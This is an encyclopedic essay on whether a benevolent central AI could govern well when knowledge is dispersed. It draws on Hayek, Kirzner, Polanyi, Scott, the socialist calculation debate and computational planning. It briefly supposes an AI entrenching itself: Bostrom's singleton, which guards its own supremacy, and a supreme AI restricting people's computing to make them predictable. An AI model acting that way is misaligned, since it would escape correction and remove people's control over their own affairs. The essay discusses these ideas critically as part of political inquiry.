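# Can a benevolent central AI govern well when knowledge is dispersed?

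## Good intentions, discernment and power

A benevolent central AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that sincerely wants what is good for everyone and has central authority over them. Whether it could govern well is a recent form of an old question in political philosophy and economics about how much any ruler, however kind, can know about the people they rule. The difficulty is that knowledge is dispersed. Facts about particular people, places and moments are scattered across many minds, and no single mind holds them all. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how a society can make good use of such knowledge, a question now called the knowledge problem. Asking whether a benevolent AI could govern well assumes its good intentions, and whether engineers could build an AI with such intentions is a separate question.

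To govern well, a ruler needs goodwill, the discernment to see what a particular case calls for, and the power to act on it. For example, an old man comes home from hospital and stops eating because his new denture hurts. His son, who lives abroad, loves him and has money, but doesn't know about the denture, so he pays a care agency to deliver hot dinners, which go in the bin. The cleaner is fond of the old man and has seen him wince, but she has no authority to book a dentist or spend the son's money. The agency's manager knows about the denture and could arrange an appointment in five minutes, but he does nothing because the agency is paid by the meal. The old man goes hungry because the son lacks discernment, the cleaner lacks power and the manager lacks goodwill.

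The cleaner could phone the son and share that knowledge, or the son could give the cleaner a bank card and with it the power to act. Much of the dispute over central rule by an AI is about whether informing the decision-maker or delegating the decision works better, and in which cases.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith made a similar distinction between goodwill and the capacity to use it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, revised 1790), he wrote that our goodwill may extend to the whole universe, but the help we can effectively give seldom reaches beyond our own country. He left the happiness of all rational beings to God and gave man a humbler task, better suited to "the weakness of his powers, and to the narrowness of his comprehension". Anyone who proposes a benevolent central AI is in effect claiming that a machine could escape both limits.

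Gogoll (2026) suggests that collecting the facts might not be enough. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* examines why software firms with sincere values and plenty of ethical guidance still build harmful products. In one example, a developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but sees this as an engineering trade-off and never as a question of privacy. Even a developer who did raise the matter might find that managers trust engineers on code but discount them on ethics. Gogoll's argument is conceptual and rests on other people's field studies, but it adds to the case of the denture the point that somebody has to recognise what a fact means for the person concerned, and somebody else has to believe them.

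### The ruler's ignorance before Hayek

The oldest of these arguments is also the most favourable to a wise ruler. In Plato's *Statesman* (translated in 1925), an unnamed visitor argues that the only true government is rule by those who possess the science of ruling, whether or not they govern by law. He considers law a poor substitute for such a ruler, because people and their actions differ and human life is always changing, so no simple rule can suit everybody at all times. The visitor compares the lawgiver to an athletics trainer who sets a large class the same exercises because he cannot work out what is best for each physique. He asks how anyone could sit beside each person all his life and tell him exactly what to do, and adds that a ruler who could do that would hardly hamper himself by writing laws.

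Plato's visitor gives a second example, of a physician who leaves written instructions for his patients before a long journey. If he comes back early and finds that the winds have changed, he will alter the treatment, and it would be absurd to hold him to his own note. Plato settles for what he calls the next best thing, letting nobody break the written law, only when no such expert is available.

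This ruler has to fall back on general rules because he lacks time and cannot be everywhere. An AI that ran in billions of copies might not have these limits, so the argument leaves open the possibility that it could govern without such rules, which the later writers try to rule out. The argument also shows how much power a claim to complete discernment can be used to justify. The visitor thinks it hardly matters whether the subjects consent, just as a physician who cures an unwilling patient is still a physician.

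Smith raises a different objection. His "man of system" is a reformer who cannot bear the smallest departure from his own plan of government and imagines he can arrange people as a hand arranges chess pieces. But unlike chess pieces, which move only when the hand moves them, every piece in society has "a principle of motion of its own". Smith thought society would do well if the plan agreed with how people were inclined to act, but expected misery and disorder if the two conflicted. More time to plan would not solve this, because people respond to the plan. Smith did allow that a statesman needs some general idea of good policy, but he objected to insisting on carrying it out all at once and against all opposition. He contrasted the man of system with a reformer moved by benevolence, who adapts his arrangements to people's habits and, like the Athenian lawgiver Solon, settles for the best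 laws they can bear.

Smith also held that every man is better suited to take care of himself than anyone else, since he feels his own pleasures and pains directly and other people's only by reflection. After himself, he knows best how things are likely to affect the people he lives with, so Smith's claim is about knowledge as much as affection.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill took up the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. He answered that the despot would also have to be all-seeing. The despot would need correct, detailed information on every branch of administration in every district, and would have to attend to all of it in a twenty-four-hour day. Failing that, he would have to be able to pick out honest and able subjects to do the work, and the few he could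 trust to supervise them. Delegating would therefore still leave him with a problem of discernment, now about people. Mill thought that even if a ruler had the superhuman mental energy to overcome these difficulties, the result would still be bad because the people would become passive, which is an objection to the power itself that more information would not answer.

### Hayek and the price of tin

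In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) turned these scattered remarks about the ignorance of rulers into a general argument. He first supposed, for the sake of argument, that a single planner knew all the resources, all the ways of using them and everyone's preferences. Finding the best use would then be a problem of pure logic. Economists had already stated the condition for solving it: the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. That rate is the amount of one good that just makes up for the loss of a little of another. Suppose one workshop needs two extra kilos of aluminium to keep up its output after giving up a kilo of tin, while a second workshop would need five. If the first trades a kilo of tin to the second for three kilos of aluminium, both gain, and such gains remain possible until the two rates are equal.

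A single mind with all the relevant facts could calculate the best allocation of resources, but Hayek objected that no one ever has them all. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people, so assuming that one mind has them assumes the problem away.

Hayek then distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best of it, though somebody would still have to choose them. The other kind is knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as knowing that a machine is idle, that a worker has an unused skill, or that a warehouse has surplus stock to draw on when deliveries fail. A shipper who fills the half-empty holds of tramp steamers earns his living from this kind of knowledge. Henderson (2024) gives a household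 example in *Teaching Notes on Hayek*. His dishwasher was leaving streaks, so he called a repairman, who charged a minimum of $69.95 and within five minutes told him to use powder instead of liquid detergent. Henderson was angry for a few minutes, until he remembered Hayek and realized he had paid for the repairman's knowledge.

Hayek gave two reasons in the essay why people could not simply report such things to a centre. One is that a central authority works with statistics, and compiling them means lumping together items that differ in place, quality and other particulars, when the decision may depend on those differences. The other is speed. Economic problems arise from change, and production keeps going only through constant small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in at once when another fails. By the time a board had collected the reports and sent out its orders, the circumstances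 might have changed. Both reasons depend partly on the administrative methods of 1945, so they may have less force against a machine that can store every item separately and answer within a second.

Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with the person on the spot, who knows the particulars of the case. But he recognised that this knowledge is not enough, because a manufacturer must also fit his decisions to events around the world that he has never heard of. Hayek's best-known example shows how prices help. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails, the price of tin rises. Users economise, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so their users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without needing to know whether demand rose or supply fell, and hardly any of them know the cause.

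A buyer learns from a price only how scarce a thing has become relative to other things. That is enough for the two workshops. If tin costs four times as much per kilo as aluminium, each workshop will swap one for the other until its own rate of substitution is also four. The two rates become equal even though neither owner has heard of the other. Hayek admitted that this arrangement works less well as prices grow rigid, and that a single mind with all the information might in principle reach the same result. The tin example is an illustration, and Hayek presented no measurements.

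The market also covers only things that have a price. Gogoll points out that no comparable mechanism gathers knowledge that bears on ethics, and much of what a benevolent ruler would care about is of that sort. For example, the son could not have learned about the denture from a market signal.

Some knowledge is also hard to report because it is tacit. Tacit knowledge is know-how and judgement that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, like a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. It overlaps with dispersed knowledge but is not the same thing. Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3803* (2022) reproduces a 1952 passage in which Hayek says that a merchant's knowledge cannot be formulated in generic propositions or acquired once and for all. Yet a merchant can tell someone that a ship leaves half empty on Tuesday, or type it into a form, even though that fact is local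 and short-lived. His technique for finding out such facts, which Hayek mentions in the same passage, seems much more tacit. An argument that AI cannot collect one kind of knowledge may therefore not apply to the other.

Hayek's essay belongs to the socialist calculation debate, a dispute among economists over whether a planned economy could allocate resources rationally without market prices. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started it with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which complained that many socialists had never engaged with economics at all. According to Wikipedia's article on Mises's essay, he was answering a book by Otto Neurath in favour of central planning, and he argued that if the state owned the means of production, capital goods such as machines could have no prices. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board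 could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. By 1945 Hayek had moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. Joseph Schumpeter had claimed that when consumers value finished goods, they also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that the value of those means follows from the value of the goods only for a mind that also knows all the conditions of supply.

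### Ruling by command and ruling by rules

How much a central AI needs to know depends greatly on what it is supposed to do with its authority. Suppose it manages a fishery. It could tell each boat where to go and what to catch, which would require most of what the skippers know about currents, nets and crews. Or it could cap the total catch, punish cheating and leave the rest to the skippers. It would still have to estimate the stock of fish and detect breaches, but it would need to know little else.

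An AI that decides production or allocation by command is a central planner. In the chapter excerpted as Mises Daily's *Socialist Calculation*, Hayek defined planning as an authority prescribing the quantities to produce, the methods to use or the prices to fix. By that definition, an AI that fixed every price but let its subjects choose the quantities would still be a planner, and so would Lange's planning board.

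The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom stresses that it could contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own. Such a machine might only enforce certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is what Bostrom chiefly values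 in them.

Several of the older arguments apply to an AI that issues commands but not to one that only enforces rules. This is mostly true of Hayek's argument, because an AI that leaves decisions to the person on the spot uses local knowledge without collecting it. It is also true of Mill's point that a despot has only twenty-four hours in a day to supervise everything. Plato's objection applies instead to an AI that only enforces rules, because general rules treat unlike cases alike. Smith's chessboard argument applies most directly to an AI that issues commands, but people have their own principle of motion under rules too, and may move in ways the rule-maker did not foresee.

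Rules do not settle every worry about power, either. Mill imagined a despot who held his power in reserve and let the nation manage its affairs almost as if it governed itself. He thought this would remove many of the evils of despotism, but the citizens would have their liberty only because the ruler allowed it. Sooner or later public opinion would go against him, and he would have to either give way, and cease to be a despot, or put the opposition down.

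### Four positions

People disagree about whether a benevolent central AI could know enough to govern well and whether it should have supreme power, and a person's view on the first question does not settle the second. Someone may think that an AI could learn all it needs and still refuse to put it in charge. Doubt that any centre can know the details may also lead someone to want a supreme enforcer of a few rules.

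Sceptics about central knowledge hold that no machine can gather at a centre much of the knowledge needed to govern well. Optimists about central knowledge hold that AI can gather enough of it, quickly enough, to use it well. Defenders of a singleton hold that only a single supreme power can do some of the good that people need, and that a benevolent AI should therefore have that power. Pluralists hold that no single power should be supreme, however kind or knowledgeable it is.

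## The case that much knowledge cannot be gathered at a centre

Sceptics about gathering knowledge at a centre make four separate claims: knowledge is scattered and goes out of date on its way to the centre; much of it is tacit; some of it does not exist until somebody acts and takes a risk; and people form some of their preferences through the exchanges a central plan would replace. Better sensors and faster computers would weaken some of these claims much more than others, so a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

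### Facts that go stale on the way

The oldest claim is that knowledge is hard to transmit to a centre. In the Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?*, Eamonn Butler argues that much of what people could send to a planner would be out of date before it arrived. A friend of his from Eastern Europe once collected data for the planners' computers, but the operators threw his figures away because they knew their machines couldn't solve the problem.

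Planners have tended to treat this as an engineering problem. According to *AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay by the Cosmos Institute, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they eventually balked at the cost. Oskar Lange, who had defended planning against Hayek, came to regard the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists working on AI, thinks Lange and his successors misread Hayek's argument as being only about transmitting knowledge.

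Part of Hayek's argument was about the difficulty of transmitting knowledge to a centre, and engineering can solve much of that problem. A sensor in a ship's hold can report at once that the ship is half empty, and if the ship won't sail for days, the centre has time to use the report. Hayek's complaints about delay and crude statistics now apply mainly to facts that no instrument can detect, or that change before the centre can respond.

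In *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, the economist Israel Kirzner (1984) restated the claim as a problem that is harder to solve with engineering. He imagined planners who sincerely want the best use of resources. They can search for information they know they lack, but they cannot plan a search for something they do not know is missing. In his example, a man needs to speak to a colleague and sets out to find the telephone number. The number may already be on the list beside his phone, the colleague may be standing in the room, or the colleague may be the wrong person to call. The man's plan can therefore fail even if he finds the number. Kirzner thought a central planner would suffer more from this problem than anyone else, because other people hold most of the relevant facts and the planner does not know where to look.

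In a comment published with Kirzner's article, the economist Leonid Hurwicz replied that most people decide without complete and accurate information, and that "this difficulty arises for everyone, not just for planners". Economists also have well-developed theories of how to search sensibly under uncertainty. Kirzner answers that people in markets profit from finding what everyone else has overlooked. If a town is short of ladders while a merchant twenty miles away has a shed full, anyone who notices the price gap can profit from it, and nobody has to know beforehand where it is.

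A central AI could copy some of this by paying people to point out its mistakes. It would still have to decide which reports deserved payment, and people might have reasons to send false ones. It could also keep so many records that it hardly needed to know where to look. A camera in the old man's kitchen would have recorded him wincing, and a machine could plausibly connect the wince with the uneaten dinners.

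### Skills that people cannot put into words

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) explained why people cannot report some of what they know, even when they are willing and have plenty of time. He distinguished between attending to a thing and relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman watches the ball and relies on his feel for the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Skilled people rely on many particulars that they are not attending to, so they cannot list them. Recognising a face works similarly. The British police used a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others.

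Writing out the principle doesn't help much either. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider tilting by an angle *α* at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. An instructor can demonstrate and correct, but the pupil must discover the knack himself, and afterwards he cannot explain it either.

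Self-driving cars are the best objection to this claim. The Cosmos Institute quotes Polanyi's remark that learning the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill, and admits that machines now drive well. Their engineers did not need drivers to explain the skill, because a machine can learn from examples. Polanyi's own account allows for this, since the pupils he describes also acquire knowledge that nobody has told them. He shows that a centre cannot collect tacit knowledge by asking for it, but leaves open whether a centre could learn it by watching.

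The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is an unusually easy case, because the physical setting limits what can happen and the driver has few actions to choose from. Its harder case is a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. His posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from their earlier meetings give her a single impression that something is wrong. She can test that impression by changing her tone or her next question, and her reputation suffers if she misjudges him. The essay adds that AI excels at chess but falters in complicated social games. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that such predictions "have not had a great decade". An argument about what is impossible in principle also should not depend on what current systems do badly.

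A better argument in the same essay is that somebody has to decide what data to record. The bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. A system trained on those records depends on the judgement of whoever chose them, and may miss it when something outside its categories starts to matter. More cameras and microphones would reduce this problem, since the bank could record the pauses too, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a good loan. The manager also learned her categories from somewhere, and she too misses things she has never learned to look for. Researchers can study what happens when staff override an algorithm to measure whether managers like her catch what it misses.

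In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described practical knowledge of this sort among farmers and villagers, and called it metis, from a Greek word for cunning. One of his examples is the advice to New England settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. An almanac date would be wrong in a cold valley or a late spring, but the leaves respond to the weather in that place and year. A soil thermometer might do just as well, since it also responds to local weather.

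Scott worried more that states that cannot see such details will remake the world to fit their records. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could easily count. The first crop grew well but later ones did badly, because the old forest had depended on soil, insects and undergrowth that nobody had recorded. An AI that could keep a file on every tree would have less reason to simplify the forest, but it could also attempt far more ambitious schemes. Another commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay, who thinks Scott a better guide here than Hayek, expects states with such tools to plan much more than they do now and to cause significant damage. Scott thought large-scale capitalism also makes the world more uniform wherever uniformity is profitable.

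### Facts that do not exist yet

Even a planner who could record everything and learn every skill would know only what there was to know at the time. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) argued that competition is worth its considerable cost only because nobody knows how it will turn out. It would be absurd to hold an examination or a race if everyone knew the result in advance. Hayek held that competition is needed to discover which things are goods and how scarce they are, though economists usually take a stock of scarce goods as given. He also argued that a person's knowledge consists largely of an ability to detect certain conditions, which people can use effectively only when they learn from the market what others want. Until then, they have nothing definite to report to a government agency.

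The Cosmos Institute illustrates the point with a story of Kirzner's. A mother has tried everything to soothe her teething child. A travelling salesman offers her a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child is delighted. She then sees that the toy is just marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not acted on them. *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge* (2005) sets out Kirzner's distinction between information-knowledge, which she had, and action-knowledge, which she lacked. Kirzner held that action-knowledge comes from alertness, a readiness to notice opportunities that one was not looking for.

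The essay's other example is the Sony Walkman. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had seen people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, however portable it was, and the rest of the company objected. Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. The Cosmos Institute argues that no survey of what people wanted, however large, could have led Sony to the Walkman, because putting it on sale was part of what made people want one.

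These two cases differ in a way that matters for AI. In the story of the toy, every relevant fact already existed, and someone only had to combine them. A machine that searched through millions of combinations of household objects and common complaints might well suggest marbles in a jar. The Cosmos Institute denies that alertness is inference from known data, but the toy is a poor example because the mother could have inferred the idea from what was in her kitchen.

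The Walkman is a better example, because nobody could look up whether people would pay for such a player before anyone had offered them one. Even here, the essay somewhat overstates its case, because Morita did have data. He had watched what people did, which turned out to be a better guide than their survey answers. A central AI could watch far more people than he could, and it might have made the same guess. But it would still have had to make some players and sell them to find out whether the guess was right.

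Recent academic sceptics rely heavily on this claim. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), argue that the knowledge a planner needs arises only within a market with private property, so no advance in computing could supply it. When a reader of her blog, Knowledge Problem, asked whether future AI might make central planning more feasible, the economist Lynne Kiesling replied that our limits are "deeper than AI can address" and referred him to a 2023 article by Phelan and Wenzel for the full argument.

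### Whether a central AI could run its own experiments

A central AI could test products itself instead of waiting for entrepreneurs. It could make ten thousand players, sell them in one city and count the buyers. If it charged a real price, so that people had to give up something else to buy one, it would learn much the same thing from the sales as Sony did. The knowledge comes from the trial, and nothing in Hayek's argument implies that only a private company can run one. But a central AI would lack variety in its guesses, an outside check on failure, and rivals free to try what it had turned down.

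Variety matters most when nobody can calculate the odds. Foss and Klein (2010) contrast Kirzner's alertness with what they call judgement, which is business decision-making when neither the range of possible outcomes nor their probabilities are known. Sensible people will then disagree, and their disagreement is useful. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of seeing the promise in a strange product, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one mind considers the product ten times and reaches the same verdict every time, the chance stays at 10%.

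A central AI could reduce this handicap by running many versions of itself, trained differently and encouraged to disagree. But a dissenting version is useful only if it can spend money on an idea the majority thinks is foolish. Giving it that power moves the right to decide away from the centre, which is roughly what the sceptics recommend.

An entrepreneur also risks something of his own. A benevolent AI may not need that risk to make it careful, since it already cares about the result. But losses also stop bad projects. When customers will not pay, the entrepreneur runs out of money and the project ends, even if he still believes in it. A central AI that could keep supplying its own project would have to recognise the failure itself, using the same standards that led it to approve the project. Binding itself to a budget and a closing date would help. Losses are an imperfect test, though,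 because they also end good projects whose backers run out of money too early.

The lack of rivals is harder to fix. If Sony had turned the Walkman down, another company could have tried it, but nobody else is allowed to make a product that a central planner has turned down. For this reason Hayek compared the market with an arrangement in which people could produce a good only with the authorities' permission. An AI that ran experiments and left everyone else free to run their own would not have this problem, and it would no longer be a central planner in Hayek's sense.

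The Walkman only partly supports this argument, because the bet came from the top of Sony, where Morita, the co-founder, overruled the people below him. The case shows the value of being able to bet against prevailing opinion and of leaving customers free to ignore the result, but it is little evidence that good ideas usually come from the person on the spot. It is also a single success chosen with hindsight, so it can't show how many equally confident hunches failed. According to another comment on the Cosmos Institute essay, big firms often have the tools, and employees with the right idea, before those employees leave and start a rival. An AI that judged such ideas better could replace some trial and error with planning.

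Hayek explained why better evidence is hard to find. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an observer would have to know the facts already, and then nobody would need the competition. He thought one could check only whether societies that relied on competition discovered more than others, and he believed history strongly confirmed that they did. But those societies also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much a central AI's experiments would miss.

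### Preferences that form along the way

The fourth claim is that many wants do not yet exist for a planner to discover. The Adam Smith Institute article gives the example of a shopper who goes in for one thing and comes out with something quite different. People may not know what they would choose until they face the choice. The Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that trading changes the people who trade. Once people owned a Walkman, music took a different place in their day, and they began to want things they had not wanted before. A plan that replaced trading would therefore remove part of the process that forms the preferences the plan was supposed to serve.

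This problem applies to some extent even to steady needs. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, consider the suggestion that a planner could work from facts about human nature, such as the need for water. They reply that people trade water off against other things, so its worth to them depends on how they value everything else. Someone may happily let the lawn die to save on the water bill, or may give up a holiday to keep it green.

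More sensors would do little about this. They could measure people's present wants precisely, but not the wants they would have had under a different arrangement. An AI could offer new things and watch how tastes changed, as shops do now, but it would then be shaping the wants by which it judged its own success. For example, if it supplied only quiet indoor pastimes for twenty years, people might become satisfied with them.

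But this claim applies to markets as well. Advertisers also shape wants, and a want is not a good guide to a person's welfare just because it grew out of trade. A benevolent AI might help people notice that they kept buying things they regretted. The sceptic can fairly answer that sellers push people in different directions, and no single seller decides what everybody will come to like. That is a reason to worry more about how much influence one agency has than about how much it knows.

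The Cosmos Institute discusses a proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute for a system between the market and central planning. They argue that markets pay for things like hours, subscriptions and attention because measuring the benefit to each customer would cost too much. They suggest competing AI intermediaries that would represent groups of consumers, assess how much good a service had done them, and pay the supplier accordingly. The Cosmos Institute objects that each intermediary would have to turn somebody's idea of a good life into criteria it could score, and that most people would never look at those criteria. The Cosmos Institute also doubts that choosing between rival theories of one's own good is better than choosing between products. But a person who asked for help sleeping better might easily judge the result, so the objection seems stronger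 for vague aims than for definite ones.

### Modelling people who have AIs of their own

Hayek also had a more general reason to doubt that one mind could grasp a whole society. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about psychology, he described the mind as an apparatus for classifying things and argued that any such apparatus must be more complex than what it classifies. For example, an object with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. A machine that registers every setting needs at least ten switches of its own, plus other parts to act on what it registers. To model itself in the same detail, the machine would need room for a copy of all its switches and other parts, which it does not have. Hayek concluded that a brain could never explain its own workings in full detail, although it could understand the principle on which it worked. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical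 Liberalism* traces this view of the mind and its limits through all of his writing.

The argument is consistent with a larger mind modelling a smaller one, so an AI far more complex than a human brain might model one person, or a village. Whether it could model eight billion people who respond to one another would depend on its capacity compared with that of all of them together.

If those people have AIs of their own, however, cheaper computing no longer automatically favours the centre, because the same chips that make the central AI more powerful also do so for its subjects' assistants. Robson and Tosi argue that a planning AI would have to model how all these other AIs behave, including how each of them models the rest. They call this impossible unless nearly all citizens let their AIs share data with one another. They also say the planner would have to track the relevant thoughts of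 every participant in the world economy in real time, but governing usually requires much less than that.

Suppose a central AI publishes traffic forecasts for two bridges, and every driver has an assistant that reads them. Some drivers avoid crowds, so if the AI forecasts that a share *x* of the traffic will use the north bridge, the share that does is 0.9 − 0.8*x*. A forecast of 25% therefore sends 70% of drivers there and is badly wrong. But the AI can find a forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it, without modelling any driver's brain. It solves *x* = 0.9 − 0.8*x* and announces 50%.

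The AI does need to know the formula, and the drivers can change it. Their assistants might start to predict that other assistants will stay away, or half the town might install new software overnight. The AI would then have to learn the new response from its mistakes. Those mistakes are tolerable if it only forecasts traffic or sets a toll, but less so if it orders each driver to a particular bridge at a particular minute. Hayek similarly held, in his 1968 lecture, that economic theory can predict the general pattern of an economy but not particular events. So his argument about complexity counts against an AI that must foresee each person's conduct, but hardly against one that needs only the pattern.

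A supreme AI could also get around this problem by limiting how much computing its subjects may own. It would understand them better because it had made them easier to predict, much as the Prussian foresters did with their trees.

### Judging the planner and the market by the same standard

Hayek granted that if one computer held all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire, society could produce more than it does under competition. But he thought it unfair to judge the market by an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, and wanted people to compare it with the other available methods. Critics often accuse sceptics of central planning of the reverse, demanding perfection of the planner while excusing the market's faults. By Hayek's test, an imperfect AI should also be compared with actual markets, including their monopolies and pollution.

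Hurwicz judged Kirzner's case for the market "not proven". Economists can prove that competitive markets use resources efficiently, but the proof assumes that there are no externalities and that firms gain no advantage from growing larger. It also applies only once prices have settled, and later work showed that they do not always settle, even in perfectly competitive markets. Hurwicz accepted that under these favourable assumptions the price system coordinates people with the fewest possible variables, which supports Hayek. But where production becomes cheaper with scale, there may be no efficient decentralised method that uses a finite number of variables. Hurwicz did not defend central planning, and he agreed with Kirzner that a large modern state is too big to set outputs and prices product by product.

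Kirzner claimed only that wrong prices gave alert people a reason to correct them, not that prices were right. The Cosmos Institute is more vulnerable to the complaint, because it puts the whole burden of proof on those who think AI could plan. It argues that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system cannot reverse the decision. This is a good reason not to abolish prices because of a forecast about AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose changes that people can try in one town and reverse.

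Several readers of the Cosmos Institute essay also thought its test was too strict, because society could become far more centralised than it is today even if total planning is impossible. One compared an ant colony with a human body. In both, the parts do most of the work locally, but the body gathers vastly more information in one place. The commenter expected AI to make the world more like a body.

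Kirzner's article describes each firm as an island of central planning in a sea of competition. A firm gains from planning, for instance by avoiding duplicated work, but as it grows, the knowledge scattered inside it becomes harder to find and use. Kirzner expected firms to grow until the extra difficulty cancelled the extra gain. If AI makes scattered knowledge easier to use, the same reasoning implies larger firms and more central direction, which is close to what Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig predict.

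## The case that AI can gather the knowledge and use it

People who think knowledge can be gathered and used centrally have to defend two claims. The first is that a machine with all the relevant facts could work out what to do before the facts went out of date. The second is that it could get those facts. The first claim is much older, and computers have made it steadily easier to defend.

### Lange's computer and the balanced plan

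In 1936, Oskar Lange proposed a planning board that would find the right prices by trial and error. By the 1960s, he considered that method old-fashioned. If he were answering Hayek again, he wrote, he would put the equations of supply and demand on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He argued that the market solves the equations slowly, goes through booms and slumps, and may never settle. Wrong prices in a market also make some people richer and others poorer, while a computer can test them in its memory without hurting anyone. Lange didn't propose to abolish markets, though. He accepted that some problems would be too big for any computer, and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods.

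Input–output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief introduced, gives a simple version of the sum. Industries use up one another's products, so an economy has to make more of each thing than its final users want. Suppose it produces only coal and steel. Each tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of coal and 0.1 tonnes of steel to produce, and each tonne of steel takes 0.4 tonnes of coal and 0.2 tonnes of steel. Households want 60 tonnes of coal and 30 tonnes of steel. If *c* and *s* are the total outputs, then

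*c* = 0.2*c* + 0.4*s* + 60

*s* = 0.1*c* + 0.2*s* + 30

and the answer is 100 tonnes of coal and 50 tonnes of steel.

Economists write any number of such equations together as *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Here *x* is the list of total outputs, *d* is the list of what final users want, and *A* is a table in which each column lists the inputs needed to make one unit of a product. *Ax* is what the industries themselves use up. A computer can find *x* in rounds. Making the households' 60 and 30 tonnes uses up 24 tonnes of coal and 12 of steel, making those uses up another 9.6 and 4.8, and the totals approach 100 and 50. For this to work, the table's spectral radius, which measures how fast the rounds shrink, must be below one (Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). In the example it is 0.4, so each round is 40% as large as the one before.

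The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott wanted to plan a whole economy in this way, using physical quantities and counting costs in hours of labour. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), they estimated how long the calculation would take for 10 million products on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s. The textbook method would have taken about 1.5 million years, and a method that works in rounds would have taken about three years. But most entries in the table are zero, since a product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs, and a program that skipped the zeros would finish in 17 minutes. They admitted that this figure leaves out the work of gathering the data, for which they proposed a network of cheap personal computers with a spreadsheet for every enterprise.

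### Choosing a plan is harder than adding one up

In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) objected that the 17-minute calculation only adds up the resources needed for a plan somebody has already chosen. It takes as given how much of everything the economy should produce, and it allows only one way of making each product. Suppose the steelworks could switch to a process that needs less coal and more labour. Whether that is an improvement depends on what else people could do with the coal and the labour, which in turn depends on choices throughout the rest of the economy.

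To choose recipes and outputs together, a planner needs linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for such problems. The planner weights each product by its worth and looks for the plan with the largest weighted total that the available resources allow. In an earlier essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Shalizi estimated how long this would take for a whole economy. With the best methods of the time, the work grew roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose. A problem a thousand times larger therefore took about 30 billion times as long.

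The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place as a separate quantity. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and the computing time rises to roughly a thousand years. Computing only the right prices and letting people trade at them wouldn't help, since Shalizi knew of no way to find those prices that was easier than finding the plan. Planning separate parts of the economy independently would be much faster, but each part would be very like a firm, and coordinating them would require something very like a market. He estimated that computers would need another half century to close the gap if their speed kept doubling at the usual rate.

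They have moved faster than that on at least some problems of this size. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a linear program with 13.6 billion quantities in 32 minutes, using 76 graphics processors. Much of the gain comes from a different method, which Applegate, Díaz, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, developed for problems too large for older methods. The computer keeps a trial plan and a trial set of prices. It cuts back activities that lose money at those prices, raises the price of whatever the plan overuses, and repeats. This is close to what Lange's board was meant to do in 1936, but the trial prices are used only in the calculation, so nobody has to buy or sell at them.

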